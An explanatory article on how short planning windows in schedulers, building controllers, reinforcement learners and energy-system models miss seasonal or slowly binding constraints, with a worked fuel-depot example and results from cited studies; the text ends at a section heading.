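# Short planning horizons in deployed AI systems and the slow or seasonal constraints they miss

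## What is a planning horizon, and what can fall outside it?

A planning horizon, or planning window, is how far ahead a system adds up costs and benefits when it chooses what to do now. The software that picks which power stations will run tomorrow has one, often a day long, and so does a heating controller that uses the weather forecast. Events beyond the horizon do not affect the choice, however certain they are, unless the designer has included them in the problem some other way. Control engineers and AI researchers call a system *myopic* when it gives no weight, or too little, to consequences beyond its horizon. The term is not meant as a criticism, since many tasks need only a short window, and some people who work on AI alignment would build in myopia on purpose as a safety property.

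One example is a controller that plans one week ahead for a building with a very large heat store. *Optimal Operation of a Building with Electricity-Heat Networks and Seasonal Storage* (Prat, Pinson and colleagues, 2024) simulates such a building using data from a French university campus. The building has solar panels, a battery, a heat pump and a store that holds 4,640 kilowatt-hours of heat, enough to save summer heat for the cold months. The study first optimises the whole of 2021 at once, with perfect knowledge of demand, sunshine and prices. This kind of plan is called a full-horizon benchmark. It gives the best possible result, so the extra cost of any other plan measures the loss from its shorter window. In the benchmark, the store is empty at the end of February and only charges from late May to early October.

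With a one-week window in July, storing heat in the same building saves no money within the week, because the model has no heating demand between June and September. Running the heat pump to fill the store would add to the week's bill. Storing free heat from the solar collectors would leave the bill unchanged, so whether the software stores it is arbitrary. Every weekly plan is the cheapest possible for its week, but the building can still have nothing stored by October. Prat and colleagues warn of this outcome but did not measure it, because every rolling plan whose cost they report also had to leave the store at a prescribed level.

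### Planning, acting and planning again

An optimiser is software that searches a large set of possible plans for the best one. In the French building, the best plan is the one with the lowest objective, which is the cost of electricity bought from the grid minus the income from electricity sold. The actions are the flows of power between components in each hour. The constraints are the rules every plan must obey: the building gets the heat and electricity it needs, the heat pump delivers at most 15 kilowatts, and the store stays between empty and full.

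The heat in the store is a stock, meaning a quantity that today's actions change and the future inherits. Its level follows a simple account, hour by hour:

$$e_t = \rho\, e_{t-1} + \Delta t\left(\eta\, p^{\text{in}}_t - \frac{p^{\text{out}}_t}{\eta}\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the stored energy at hour $t$, $\rho$ is the share left after an hour of leakage, $p^{\text{in}}_t$ and $p^{\text{out}}_t$ are the power going in and coming out, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and $\eta$ is the efficiency of charging and of discharging, 78% each way. The store loses 0.007% of its content per hour. At these rates, 100 kilowatt-hours put in during mid-July yield about 47 in mid-December. The cheapest plan for the year still includes storing summer heat, despite these losses.

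Without stocks a planner could treat each hour on its own and lose nothing. The term $e_{t-1}$ is what ties July to December.

Most controllers of this kind replan at regular intervals instead of following one plan to the end. This method is called receding-horizon control, model predictive control or rolling-horizon optimisation. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller with a typical routine, which ran in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. Each hour, the controller reads the indoor temperature and fetches a forecast of outdoor temperature and sunshine. It then uses a small thermal model of the house to compute heating power for each of the next 24 hours, minimising the sum of the electricity bill, a penalty for discomfort and a charge on the highest power draw. It carries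 out only the first hour of the plan, by sending the thermostat the indoor temperature planned for the end of that hour, and discards the other 23. An hour later, it repeats the calculation with the 24-hour window moved forward by one hour.

The method suits a house well. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that it cut the heat pump's energy use by 18.1% relative to a constant setting, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (4.4 to 30.9%). A one-day horizon is long enough partly because the house holds heat so briefly. Their fitted model implies that a disturbance to the indoor temperature fades with a time constant of about four and a half hours, so in that model heating the house today has essentially no effect on its temperature a week later.

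The idea of planning over a moving window dates from the 1960s, and its use in industry took off in the following decade. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern method to work by Richalet and colleagues on industrial processes in the late 1970s. The method's great strength is that the planner can use each new measurement to correct errors in the model and the forecast.

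Replanning does not lengthen the window, though. A rolling one-week window first includes winter seven days before it begins. That is soon enough only if the lead time, which is how long before an event preparation must start, is seven days or less. The French heat store needs more than 24 days to fill at full power, so a week of charging fills less than a third of it.

How much of each plan the controller carries out before replanning also matters. Receding-horizon controllers usually carry out only a short part of each plan, but some schedulers execute a whole day at a time. *An optimal home energy management system for modulating heat pumps* (2020) reports that when a home system planned 24 hours ahead and carried out all 24, its energy stores were empty at the end of every run, which is known as the end-of-horizon effect.

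### Four windows that share one name

People use "horizon" loosely for at least four different lengths of time. One is the planning window defined above, which is 24 hours in the Indiana house. The others are the period over which forecasts have skill, the period over which a learning system collects its reward, and the span of past data used to build the model.

A forecast has skill for as long as it beats a naive guess. For day-by-day weather, meteorologists have long put the limit at roughly two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, got useful forecasts past 30 days from GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, by optimising the starting conditions for forecasts of 2020. It is not yet known whether anyone can find such starting conditions in real time.

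The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a live competition for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, and judges them against climatology, the record of what is normal for the time of year. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that five of the leading models beat climatology at both ranges in autumn 2025, and seven did the following winter. ECMWF says more have done so since.

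Climatology is hard to beat beyond a month because it already contains useful information about the season. In July, we know that January will be cold even though we can't forecast the temperature on 14 January. A scheduler that stops at the limit of forecast skill therefore ignores the seasonal average along with the daily detail.

The reward period matters for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. In the textbook version, the score is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk by a discount factor for every step of delay, so the sum has no fixed end. In practice, the reward period can be much shorter. Ibex-RL, the second controller that Mulayim and colleagues tested, is a reinforcement-learning system that adjusted part of its objective each midnight to increase the reward over a 24-hour plan.

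That reward included a charge on peak electricity demand, which utilities typically bill by the month. The researchers scaled the monthly price down to fit one day. This is a sensible approximation, but once a household has set its peak for the month, lower peaks add nothing to the real demand charge, and a controller with a one-day charge still makes trade-offs to avoid them.

The thermal model behind the Indiana house's predictive controller was based on 30 days of data from November and December 2022. Ibex-RL learned its starting behaviour from 29 days of data from November 2023 and began operating in January 2025. Neither training set included data from January or summer. That may be harmless for a controller that only heats, and both systems did save energy, but such limited data would be a poor basis for planning across a year.

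An event can fall inside one of these windows and outside another. A cold snap nine days away is outside a 24-hour plan but within the range of the forecasts. Next winter is beyond both, though ten years of temperature records include ten past winters. A language model has read about thousands of winters, but its training may have rewarded it only for finishing the task in front of it. The remedy depends on which window is too short. If the plan leaves out the winter, the designer can lengthen it or add a rule about the store, but a longer plan doesn't fix data that leave out the winter, because it only applies a bad model further into the future.

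### Limits that bind slowly

A slow-moving constraint is a limit that binds on a longer time scale than the planning horizon, so whether a constraint counts as slow depends on the planner. A monthly limit is slow for a scheduler that plans one day ahead, but not for one that plans a year ahead.

The French building's winter is a seasonal constraint, a need or hazard that returns every year and has to be prepared for in another season. A slowly draining store can be harder to notice because no single day's use makes much difference. *Probabilistic Energy Management for Building Climate Comfort in Smart Thermal Grids* (2016) deals with buildings that store heat in an aquifer, an underground layer that holds water. The heating runs hour by hour, while the aquifer changes over seasons. A plan that covered whole seasons in hourly detail could be too large to compute, but the plan has to span seasons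 to represent how neighbouring aquifer stores affect one another.

A cumulative cap limits the total over a period but not the timing. Gas plants in California can face emissions limits, which the California Independent System Operator (CAISO, 2018), which runs the state's electricity market, translates into a finite number of start-ups, running hours and megawatt-hours. CAISO gives the example of a plant that may run for 200 hours a month in a market that considers a single day. The remaining allowance is a stock, like heat or water, but the one-day calculation doesn't account for the fact that each hour of running today leaves one hour less at the end of the month.

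According to FERC's *Order Accepting in Part, Subject to Condition, and Rejecting in Part* (2018), a ruling by the US federal energy regulator, plants with use limits had grown to about 35,000 megawatts, more than half of the market's capacity. The definition at the time was loose and included some plants that could not run around the clock. Companies had been rationing their plants by hand, offering them only in the hours when they expected the grid to need them. That worked while peaks were predictable, but as wind and solar power grew, the grid could need a plant at almost any hour, and the market's one-day window became a practical problem.

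The current rule, in CAISO's *Opportunity Cost Calculation for Use-Limited Resources*, comes close to a formal definition of a slow-moving constraint. To qualify, a plant must have a limit on starts, running hours or output that the market cannot reflect within its optimisation horizon. It must also be able to choose when it runs, without depending on an energy source outside its control. This second condition is useful because it excludes cases such as a wind farm on a calm day, which is short of energy but has no allowance to save for later, and would not gain one from a longer horizon.

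Gradual wear is the least visible of these limits, because equipment can look fine until it fails. Engineers often convert wear into a count, such as running hours, which a planner can treat as another cap. For example, the *Opportunity Cost Calculator* from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, covers generating units whose manufacturer or insurer restricts their running hours.

Some caps need no long forecast at all, only a running account. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user set an average allowance for discomfort. They measure it in kelvin-hours, where one unit is an hour spent one degree outside the comfortable range. The controller keeps a balance:

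$$\eta(t) = \eta(t-1) + K_P\,(\alpha - v(t))$$

In this formula $\eta$ is the balance (not the efficiency above), $\alpha$ is the allowance per step, $v(t)$ is the discomfort just measured, and $K_P$ sets how strongly the controller responds. A surplus widens the temperature range that the next plan may use, and a deficit narrows it. In three six-day tests in an occupied home, average discomfort stayed close to the allowance or below it. But the balance records only past discomfort, so it doesn't account for a hard week next month, when the same allowance would be more useful.

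How much anyone can know about the later event also varies. Winter and the expiry of an annual permit are on the calendar. A dry year has no date, but decades of river records show roughly how often one comes. Many real constraints mix the two, such as a winter whose date is certain but whose severity is a matter of odds. A true surprise, such as a type of failure nobody had thought to list, has neither a date nor a known frequency, and a longer window would not have included it. Blaming a short horizon therefore makes sense only for events that were on the calendar or statistically likely. The two need different treatment, because holding water back for a dry year that never comes deprives people of water they could have used, and someone has to decide how much to hold back.

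### Which systems, and what kind of evidence

The problem arises in software that schedules power grids and reservoirs, in building controllers, in reinforcement-learning systems and in language-model agents, which are programs that repeatedly use a language model to choose the next action. In scheduling software and building controllers, the horizon is normally a number in the code. de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues find that many industry-led battery studies choose an intuitive value, such as 24 hours, without much justification, but a reader can still see the value. A reinforcement-learning system may have no explicit plan, in which case the reward and the discount factor determine its horizon. A language-model agent usually has no such number, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour how far ahead it prepares.

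Most of the measured evidence comes from optimisation and control software, much of it in simulation, because a researcher can solve the same year with and without the short window and compare the costs. There is far less evidence for learned systems. Before their own month-long trial, Mulayim and colleagues could find only 43 days of peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes, spread over four studies. That is shorter than a single winter, so none of those tests could have revealed a controller's failure to prepare for one.

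## When does a short horizon spoil a plan, and when is it harmless?

A short planning window spoils a plan when three conditions hold together:

1. A stock carries the effects of today's actions past the end of the window.
2. Preparation is slow or irreversible, so the lead time is longer than the window.
3. Nothing in the objective or the constraints stands for the later loss.

If any one of these fails, a longer window gains little or nothing. A small invented example shows how they work together.

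### A tank to fill before the storms

A depot has an empty tank with room for 60 units of fuel. Storm season opens at the end of week 20, and the depot needs all 60 units by then. Its supplier can deliver at most 5 units a week, at $10 each. Each unit in the tank at the end of a week costs $1 to hold, and each unit missing when the season opens costs $100. Filling the tank takes 60/5 = 12 weeks (the lead time), so deliveries have to start by week 9.

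Suppose the depot's software plans four weeks ahead and replans every week. For the first 16 weeks the season lies outside the window, so the cheapest four-week plan is to buy nothing. The season comes into the window at the start of week 17. The software then orders the maximum, 5 units a week, and the depot enters the season with 20 units. The depot has paid $200 for fuel and $50 for holding it (5 + 10 + 15 + 20), and the 40 missing units cost $4,000, for a total of $4,250.

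Buying 5 units a week in weeks 9 to 20 would have filled the tank for $990, with $600 for fuel and $390 for holding. This is the full-horizon benchmark, since starting earlier only adds holding costs and starting later leaves the depot short. The four-week window therefore costs $3,260 more than the benchmark. Weekly replanning didn't help, because the planner had already missed eight weeks of deliveries by the time the season entered its window.

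An eight-week window would cut the total to $2,580, and a twelve-week window to $990. A twenty-week window would also give $990, because the software would still wait until week 9 to buy. Looking further ahead than the lead time saves nothing more here, though the shortest sufficient window is harder to find when demand and prices vary.

If the supplier could deliver 15 units a week and nothing else changed, the lead time would be four weeks. The same four-week software would fill the tank for $750, and no planner with a longer window could do better.

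If fuel spoiled within a week, the depot could not build up a stock. It would have only 5 usable units when the season opened and would still be in trouble, however long its planning horizon.

The depot could also keep the four-week window and get the software to buy early by setting a minimum fuel level for each week or adding a credit for fuel left in the tank. The software can then prepare for week 20, provided someone has already worked out what week 20 requires.

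### When a late start can catch up

A one-day window is harmless in the Indiana house because the heat fades within hours. Arrow (1966), in *Optimal Capital Policy with Irreversible Investment*, describes a more extreme harmless case, a firm that can buy or sell machinery at any moment at the going price. Its best policy is myopic. At each moment, it should own machinery up to the point where the profit from the last unit just covers the cost of owning it for that moment, meaning interest, wear and any fall in its price. The firm needs to forecast only machinery prices, and only for the immediate future. It can ignore a collapse in demand expected next year because it can sell the machines when that happens.

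The rule breaks down if the firm can't sell its machines. If a boom is followed by a slump, a firm using the myopic rule keeps buying until the top of the boom and has idle machines in the slump. Arrow shows that the best plan is to stop buying before the top. The firm then keeps the same machinery through the rest of the boom and the slump, and buys again only when conditions have recovered to where they were when it stopped. It should stop at the point where the last machine's surplus in the boom offsets its shortfall in the slump, after discounting. To find that point, the firm has to look ahead as far as the recovery. A short horizon makes the firm buy too much, the reverse of the depot's mistake, because preparing for a slump means holding back.

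*Understanding the vicious cycle of myopic foresight and constrained technology deployment* (Mannhardt, Gabrielli and Sansavini, 2024) is in effect an experiment on lead time. The study modelled electricity and heating in 28 European countries from 2022 to 2050, with a carbon budget of 9.9 billion tonnes of CO₂ for the whole period. The unused budget is a stock. The study varied whether the planner looked ahead to 2050 or only four years, roughly an electoral cycle. It also varied whether new equipment could appear at once or grow only at a pace that depended on what industry had already built.

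Of the four combinations, only short foresight with slow building overshot the carbon budget, by 26%. With short foresight and instant building, the planner also delayed action, but it could still build enough to stay within the budget once the limit fell within its planning horizon. With full foresight and slow building, it started early enough.

The failed pathway also cost 23% more than the ideal one, which assumed full foresight and instant building. Short-sightedness explains only part of that increase, since slow building raises costs even for a planner with full foresight. Delay brought small, early savings. Electricity on the failed pathway cost 8% less than on the ideal one in 2024, but 59% more in 2050.

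Ten years of foresight kept emissions within the budget across a wide range of building speeds, and four years was enough if every technology could expand as fast as solar panels have in the past. Mannhardt and colleagues left construction times out of the model. If the model had included these, a planner with four years of foresight would never have started a plant that takes five years to build, however valuable it was.

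The stock also matters more in some places than in others. Karkossa, Saretta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?*, simulated the power systems of 35 European countries for 2020 to 2024. One version planned two weeks at a time and made every reservoir end each window at the level where it began, so no water could pass from one season to the next. In Norway, this destroyed the seasonal pattern of hydropower, and at times the model left up to 25% of demand unserved, partly because it underestimated Norway's river power. The same window and rule did less harm in Spain, where hydropower is less seasonal.

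For Europe as a whole, the two-week version reproduced past electricity prices slightly better than a version given data for the whole year, with an average error of 20.8% rather than 21.3%. This comparison excludes the extreme prices from hours of shortage, which the researchers replaced. Even so, a two-week window can be good enough for estimating prices in most of Europe but useless for running Norway's reservoirs.

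A fixed planning window can also become too short as the system it schedules changes. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (Göke, 2026) describes how a grid needs longer-duration storage as its share of wind and solar power grows. At around 50%, a few hours of storage are enough. Between 50% and 90%, the grid has to cover gaps of several days, and above 90% it has to balance supply and demand across seasons and even years. A one-day schedule that suits batteries will be too short for the longer-duration storage added later.

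### Why stocks run down at the end of the window

The end-of-horizon effect, which emptied the home energy system's stores in the previous section, occurs because fuel, heat or water left over at the last step has no value in the objective, while using it earlier saves money. Using it all up is therefore the correct solution to the problem as posed, which ignores everything after the last step. *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (2025) makes the same point about a power system planned over twelve monthly stages. Without some further rule, the plan gains nothing by keeping energy beyond the twelfth month.

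The mathematics of this effect goes back to economics, where it is called *turnpike theory*. Many optimal plans move towards the best steady state, stay near it for most of the period and leave it shortly before the end. A driver on a long journey does much the same by taking the motorway for most of the way, even if that means a detour at each end.

Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, illustrate this with a fishery. Let $x$ be the density of fish and $u$ the fishing rate. The population changes according to

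$$\dot{x} = x\,(5 - x - u), \qquad 0 \le u \le 5,$$

and the objective weighs income from the catch, which is proportional to $xu$, against costs. With their numbers, the best steady state has a density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25. At that rate the catch exactly matches the natural growth of the population, so it could go on for ever.

The optimal plan for a limited period first brings the density to 2.75 and then holds it there. Near the end, it switches to the maximum fishing rate of 5, because fish left when the period ends have no value in the plan. Solving the equations for this final stretch shows that it lasts about 0.23 time units and that the density falls from 2.75 to about 1.68.

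A longer planning period lengthens the middle of the plan but not the run-down of the stock at the end. This explains why receding-horizon control often avoids the problem. If the window is long enough, the run-down always falls in the part of the plan that the controller discards. But if the fishery's controller replanned over a window of 0.2 time units, the run-down would take up the whole plan. The controller would fish at the maximum rate from the first step and repeat the mistake with fewer fish each time the window moved forward.

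This version of the theory assumes constant conditions. When conditions vary by season, the best path rises and falls during the year, so the planning window has to be long enough to show which part of the cycle comes next.

In long-range planning, the end-of-horizon effect distorts what gets built as well as what gets used. Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising for the long game*, reviewed studies that use optimisation to plan national or larger energy systems over decades. Suppose such a model stops in 2050 and one option is to build a wind farm in 2045. In its simplest form, the model counts the full cost of building the wind farm but only its first few years of output. A gas turbine costs less to build and more to run, so leaving out its later years also removes much of its cost. The model is therefore biased towards gas as 2050 approaches.

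Modellers commonly correct for this by crediting the plan with a *salvage value*, which is the worth of the equipment's remaining life, or by spreading the building cost into annual payments and counting only those that fall within the modelled period. Both methods reduce the distortion without removing it. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues say that a robust treatment usually also requires running the model past the year of interest, so that the distorted final years fall outside the results.

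They found that modellers rarely extend the horizon beyond the target year. Of 181 studies that reported enough detail to compare, only 15, or about 8%, reported doing so, though some others may have done it without reporting it. Horizons also seem to be shrinking by a little over one year for each year of publication, although the confidence interval just reaches zero. Many studies stop at 2050 because climate policy does, so later studies have fewer years to cover.

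Computing power is part of the reason. Studies that optimised the whole period at once typically divided each year into only 16 time steps, whereas those with shorter foresight used 2,920. Adding twenty years to a detailed model takes a lot of computation, and the modeller doesn't intend to publish the results for those years.

### Plans that change each time someone remakes them

In *How can energy system models align with the real-world tragedy of the horizon?*, a study of Greece's power sector, Koutsandreas and Keppo (2026) report decisions up to 2050 but run their model to 2070 to keep end effects out of the results. They study a less obvious kind of short horizon, in which the planner considers every year to 2070 but gives distant years so little weight that they have almost no effect on the plan.

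The weight comes from a discount factor. A cost in year $y$, viewed from year $y_0$, counts as

$$DF_y = \frac{1}{(1 + r_y)^{\,y - y_0}}$$

of its full amount. In most energy models the rate $r$ is constant. As time passes, future costs then gain weight, but they all gain it in the same proportion. A plan that was best in 2025 is still best in 2030 unless someone learns something new.

In the Greek study, the discount rate is higher for more distant costs. Suppose it is 20% a year for costs 15 years away and 10% for costs five years away. A $100 cost 15 years away counts as about $6. Ten years later, the same cost is five years away and counts as about $62. Its weight has grown roughly tenfold, much more than the weight of closer costs, so the planner would no longer choose the old plan. Economists call this time inconsistency.

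Koutsandreas and Keppo had the planner redo the whole plan every year from 2019 to 2050, with the investments made each year becoming permanent. They tested a milder bias, which gives almost no weight to costs more than about 30 years away, and a stronger one, which does the same for costs more than about 15 years away. They also tested two climate policies, a price on each tonne of carbon and a fixed budget for total emissions.

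With the carbon price and the milder bias, early plans for 2050 included up to ten times as much gas-fired power as the model ended up using that year. The planner repeatedly postponed wind farms in its plans, then stopped doing so as the future carbon payments came closer. Revising the plan every year corrected most of the problem, and total costs ended up near those of a planner with a constant 5% rate.

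Revising the plan was not enough under the stronger bias. The planner left out wind power for most of the period, and when it later selected wind, it could not expand capacity fast enough. Gas still had a significant role in 2050, and costs remained far above those of the consistent plan. The model has no explicit construction times for power stations, so the delay came from limits on growth and from irreversible earlier investments.

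The carbon budget worked much better. A planner who discounts the future may give little weight to a carbon price due in 2045, but discounting doesn't enlarge a fixed budget. Even the strongly biased planner had to leave room for later emissions, and its costs came much closer to those of the consistent plan.

Koutsandreas and Keppo use the two bias curves as illustrations and don't claim that Greek officials discount in either way. They also make the generous assumption that no later government can abandon the carbon budget. The contrast between the cases is the useful result, because it shows that remaking a plan corrects a short view if it happens while there is still time to build.

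### The case for short forecasts

Most people and organisations manage without good forecasts of the distant future, and there is a reasonable argument that they lose little by it. Millner and Heyen (2018) make this argument with a mathematical model in *Prediction*, which the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* published in 2021. They note that a very uncertain future doesn't automatically make long-range forecasts valuable, because better forecasts will be available as that future gets closer.

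In the model, someone chooses a level $X$ in every period, such as a firm's output or the level of a tax. The ideal level $\theta$ keeps changing. The loss in each period is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(X_{n+1} - \theta_n)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,(X_{n+1} - X_n)^2 .$$

The first term is the penalty for a poor fit with present conditions. The second is the penalty for changing course, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Because the change is squared, one jump of ten units is penalized ten times as much as ten steps of one unit. This makes early warnings valuable, so the assumption works against Millner and Heyen's conclusion.

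The best policy moves $X$ towards a weighted average of its present level and the expected ideal levels in all future periods. The weights shrink by a constant factor each period. With a discount factor of 0.95 and $\alpha = 3$, which is a high adjustment cost in this model, each weight is about 0.55 times the one before, so expected conditions ten periods ahead get roughly one four-hundredth of the weight of present conditions.

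Millner and Heyen then ask how the decision-maker would prefer to divide a fixed total amount of accuracy among forecasts one period ahead, two periods ahead and so on. Most of it goes to forecasts one to four periods ahead. Very little goes to forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjustment is very costly. An early forecast of period 20 loses most of its value if a good one will arrive in period 17. If the calculation ignores that later forecasts can replace earlier ones, long-range forecasts can look more valuable than short-range ones.

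This argument is strong and applies to many everyday controllers, but two features of the model limit what it supports. First, a period is the interval between forecast updates, so ten periods could be ten days for weather or two and a half years for quarterly economic forecasts. Second, the decision-maker's objective has no end date. The result supports using short-range forecasts when the decision-maker still cares about the whole future, but it doesn't support using an objective that stops after four weeks. The depot didn't need a better storm forecast, because the date was on the calendar.

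The main limit is the lead-time condition. In the model, the decision-maker can move any distance in a single period by paying enough. The model has no ceiling like the depot's 5 units a week, and every step can be reversed. Millner and Heyen set aside one-off decisions with fixed lead times, such as what to plant. A summary by the American Economic Association, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of farmers who can't change crops a couple of months into the season. It also quotes Millner's advice to remember that "you can always adjust", but the depot in week 17 can't adjust by enough.

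The shape of the loss also matters. In the model, an error of a given size causes the same loss whether it is too high or too low. But in the storm example, a missing unit costs $100, while an unnecessary one costs $10 plus storage. Millner and Heyen acknowledge that their symmetric loss is a baseline, and that information about some states of the world would be more valuable if mistakes in those states caused larger losses.

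Most of the depot's loss from the short window comes from the ceiling. If the supplier also offered unlimited express fuel at $30 a unit, the four-week software would still start in week 17, but it would buy the missing 40 units by express in week 20, for a total cost of $1,490. The short window would then cost the depot $500 instead of $3,260.

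## How is the length of the horizon chosen?

The depot needed a twelve-week window because its tank took twelve weeks to fill. The right length is rarely this clear in real systems, where prices and demand change by the hour and a store may fill and empty many times before the event that matters. A very long window would rarely do harm if designers had perfect forecasts, a perfect model and unlimited computing, but they have none of these.

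### Why designers stop early

Computing time is the easiest drawback of a longer horizon to measure. When Prat and colleagues simulated a year in the French campus building, replanning every day, the run took 12 seconds with six-day windows and 230 seconds with 42-day windows. That difference is too small to justify a shorter plan, but computing time becomes a serious problem when the software has to evaluate many possible futures at once. If a price can move in three ways at each step, ten steps produce 59,049 price paths and twenty produce about 3.5 billion. Some designers lengthen the window with little extra computation by planning the next few days hour by hour and the following weeks in larger blocks.

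An error in the forecast for a later day can make today's decision worse. If the software wrongly forecasts a price peak 30 hours ahead, it may keep a battery full instead of selling the energy at a good price now. Forecasts usually get less accurate further ahead, so a longer horizon includes more false peaks as well as more real ones.

Errors in the model add up in a similar way when software uses each predicted step to predict the next. *HaM-World* (2026) measures the effect in a system that had learned its own model of four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The experiment kept the trained model fixed and changed only the number of steps in each plan. The best length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, scores on three of them were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual six steps, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

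### Knowing the season without knowing the weather

Seasons can be predicted much further ahead than daily weather, so the limited range of daily forecasts is no reason to leave winter out of a plan.

Vonich and Hakim trace the two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, a small error grows eightfold in 15 days. This limit applies to a single forecast of the detailed weather. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random error and extends forecast skill to about 23 days.

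Slow parts of the climate, such as the ocean, can help forecasts further ahead. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) compares machine-learning models with a conventional physical model. In the first week, the machine-learning models predicted temperatures near the ground as well as the physical model or better over land. By the third week, the physical model was better over the oceans, as one would expect, because it was the only one that simulated the ocean.

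Knowing the season doesn't require this kind of forecast. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years, far longer than most were designed to run. Six either produced runaway values or lost the seasons in the variables tested. One of the six, Pangu, stayed numerically stable but settled into a state with no seasonal cycle. Lehmann and colleagues think this is because Pangu, unlike most such models, doesn't receive the date as an input.

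They then gave two of the other models real weather from 1 January 2021 with the date changed to 1 June. Within days, both models were producing June weather. When the researchers kept the date constant throughout a run, the seasons disappeared. They also trained a small model without date input, and it remained stable but had no seasons. The seasonal cycle in these models comes from the date input and depends very little on the starting weather.

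A planner can rely on the calendar in the same way, using a forecast for the first week or two and the normal range for the time of year after that.

### A test for whether a window is long enough

A planning window is long enough when nothing that happens after it would change today's decision. Operations researchers call such a window a *forecast horizon*, and the shortest one the *minimum forecast horizon*. The name is a little misleading, because it refers to how much forecast the decision needs, not how much anyone can supply.

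Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, give a simple test for energy stores:

1. Plan over the window with the store forced to finish as empty as it can get.
2. Plan again with the store forced to finish as full as it can get.
3. Compare the store's level at the end of the first day, or of whatever stretch the controller will carry out before replanning.

If the two levels match, the window is long enough. Whatever happens later, the best final level lies between empty and full, and both extremes lead to the same action today. Prat and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of storage problems, a window is a forecast horizon if and only if it passes this test.

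The depot's four-week window fails this test in week 9, because the depot should buy nothing if the tank must be empty four weeks later but has to buy 5 units immediately if the tank must be as full as possible. The window fails in week 1 for the same reason, even though buying nothing that week is correct. A failed test therefore shows only that the window can't guarantee that today's decision is right whatever comes later.

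When the two answers differ, Prat and colleagues show how to turn the size of the gap into an upper limit on the money lost through today's decision. The calculation uses the highest and lowest prices that could occur and assumes that every later decision is right. If the two plans leave the store at nearly the same level, the loss must be small. The limit is deliberately cautious, since it allows for any sequence of prices within the range.

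Some problems have no forecast horizon. Suppose a half-full battery can fill or empty within one hour and loses 10% of the energy each way. The price is €100 now and €90 in every later hour. If the battery must finish empty, it should sell now, while the price is highest. If it must finish full, it should keep its charge, because selling a stored unit brings in €90 and replacing it costs €100. The two plans differ in the first hour however long the window is. With larger price swings they would match, because selling and buying back would clearly be worthwhile.

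Prat and colleagues applied the test to four imaginary stores, using Danish electricity prices from September to December 2024. The controller carried out 24 hours of each plan. Two of the stores could fill in 12 hours and empty in 9, yet planning for them often required more than 48 hours of foresight. The other two took 56 hours to fill and always required well over 48. The longest window required was 410 hours, or about 17 days. The required window changed a lot from day to day, so any fixed window would have been too short on some days or needlessly long on others.

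An earlier study, *Control of Energy Storage with Market Impact* (Cruise, Flatley and colleagues, 2018), found horizons of one to fifteen days in examples based on British prices. The horizon was typically of the same order as the time the store took to fill or empty when run optimally. If a store repeats exactly the same cycle, the horizon is no longer than one cycle, which is at most a year for a store that fills every summer and empties every winter.

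### Thirty-six days in a campus building

The campus building is harder to test than a battery on its own because its battery, heat pump and heat store all affect one another. For each day of 2021, Prat and colleagues lengthened the window one day at a time until the forced-empty and forced-full plans matched for the first day. The required length varied over the year, rising sharply when the heat store became empty or full, and the longest window needed was 36 days.

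A 36-day window is longer than the 24 days the heat store takes to fill at full power. It also extends beyond the range of reliable forecasts, so the building's operators could not expect to get the calculated result just by adopting it.

The number should also be read with some caution because the test prescribes the store's final level. If the plan could end at any level, a 36-day window opening in early July would miss the winter, as the one-week window did, because it closes in August, before heating demand returns.

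Prat and colleagues then tried much shorter windows, with a target for the heat store at the end of each one. They took the targets from the best plan for 2020, found by optimising the whole year at once. For comparison, they ran a common alternative in which every window must end with the stores at the level where they began. The costs for 2021 were as follows.

| Planning window | Required final level of the heat store | Cost for the year | Above the full-horizon benchmark |
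|---|---|---:|---:|
| Whole year | Set only for the end of the year | €1,362 | 0% |
| 4 or 5 days | Taken from the 2020 plan | No feasible plan | – |
| 6 days | Taken from the 2020 plan | €1,421 | 4.31% |
| 10 days | Taken from the 2020 plan | €1,402 | 2.87% |
| 20 days | Taken from the 2020 plan | €1,389 | 1.95% |
| 30 days | Taken from the 2020 plan | €1,382 | 1.44% |
| 42 days | Taken from the 2020 plan | €1,375 | 0.92% |
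| 42 days | Same as at the start of the window | €1,518 | 11.42% |

A six-day plan with a seasonal target did far better than a 42-day plan without one. The 42-day plan had seven times as much information about the near future, but its final-level rule stopped it from building up heat from one window to the next. It followed short-term price movements and missed the seasonal pattern.

The results for four and five days are missing because the software sometimes has no plan that obeys all its rules. The targets rise and fall during the year, and the equipment can't always reach the next one in so little time. Prat and colleagues point out that a designer can avoid this by letting the store miss its target at a high penalty.

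All these runs used perfect foresight. Within each window, the software was given the exact demand, sunshine and prices, and only the targets came from another year. Real forecasts would raise the costs, probably more for the 42-day windows than for the six-day ones. The study also covers only one building and one pair of years, so the 4.31% loss shows that the method can work, but it is not an estimate of the typical loss.

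### The best window when forecasts are wrong

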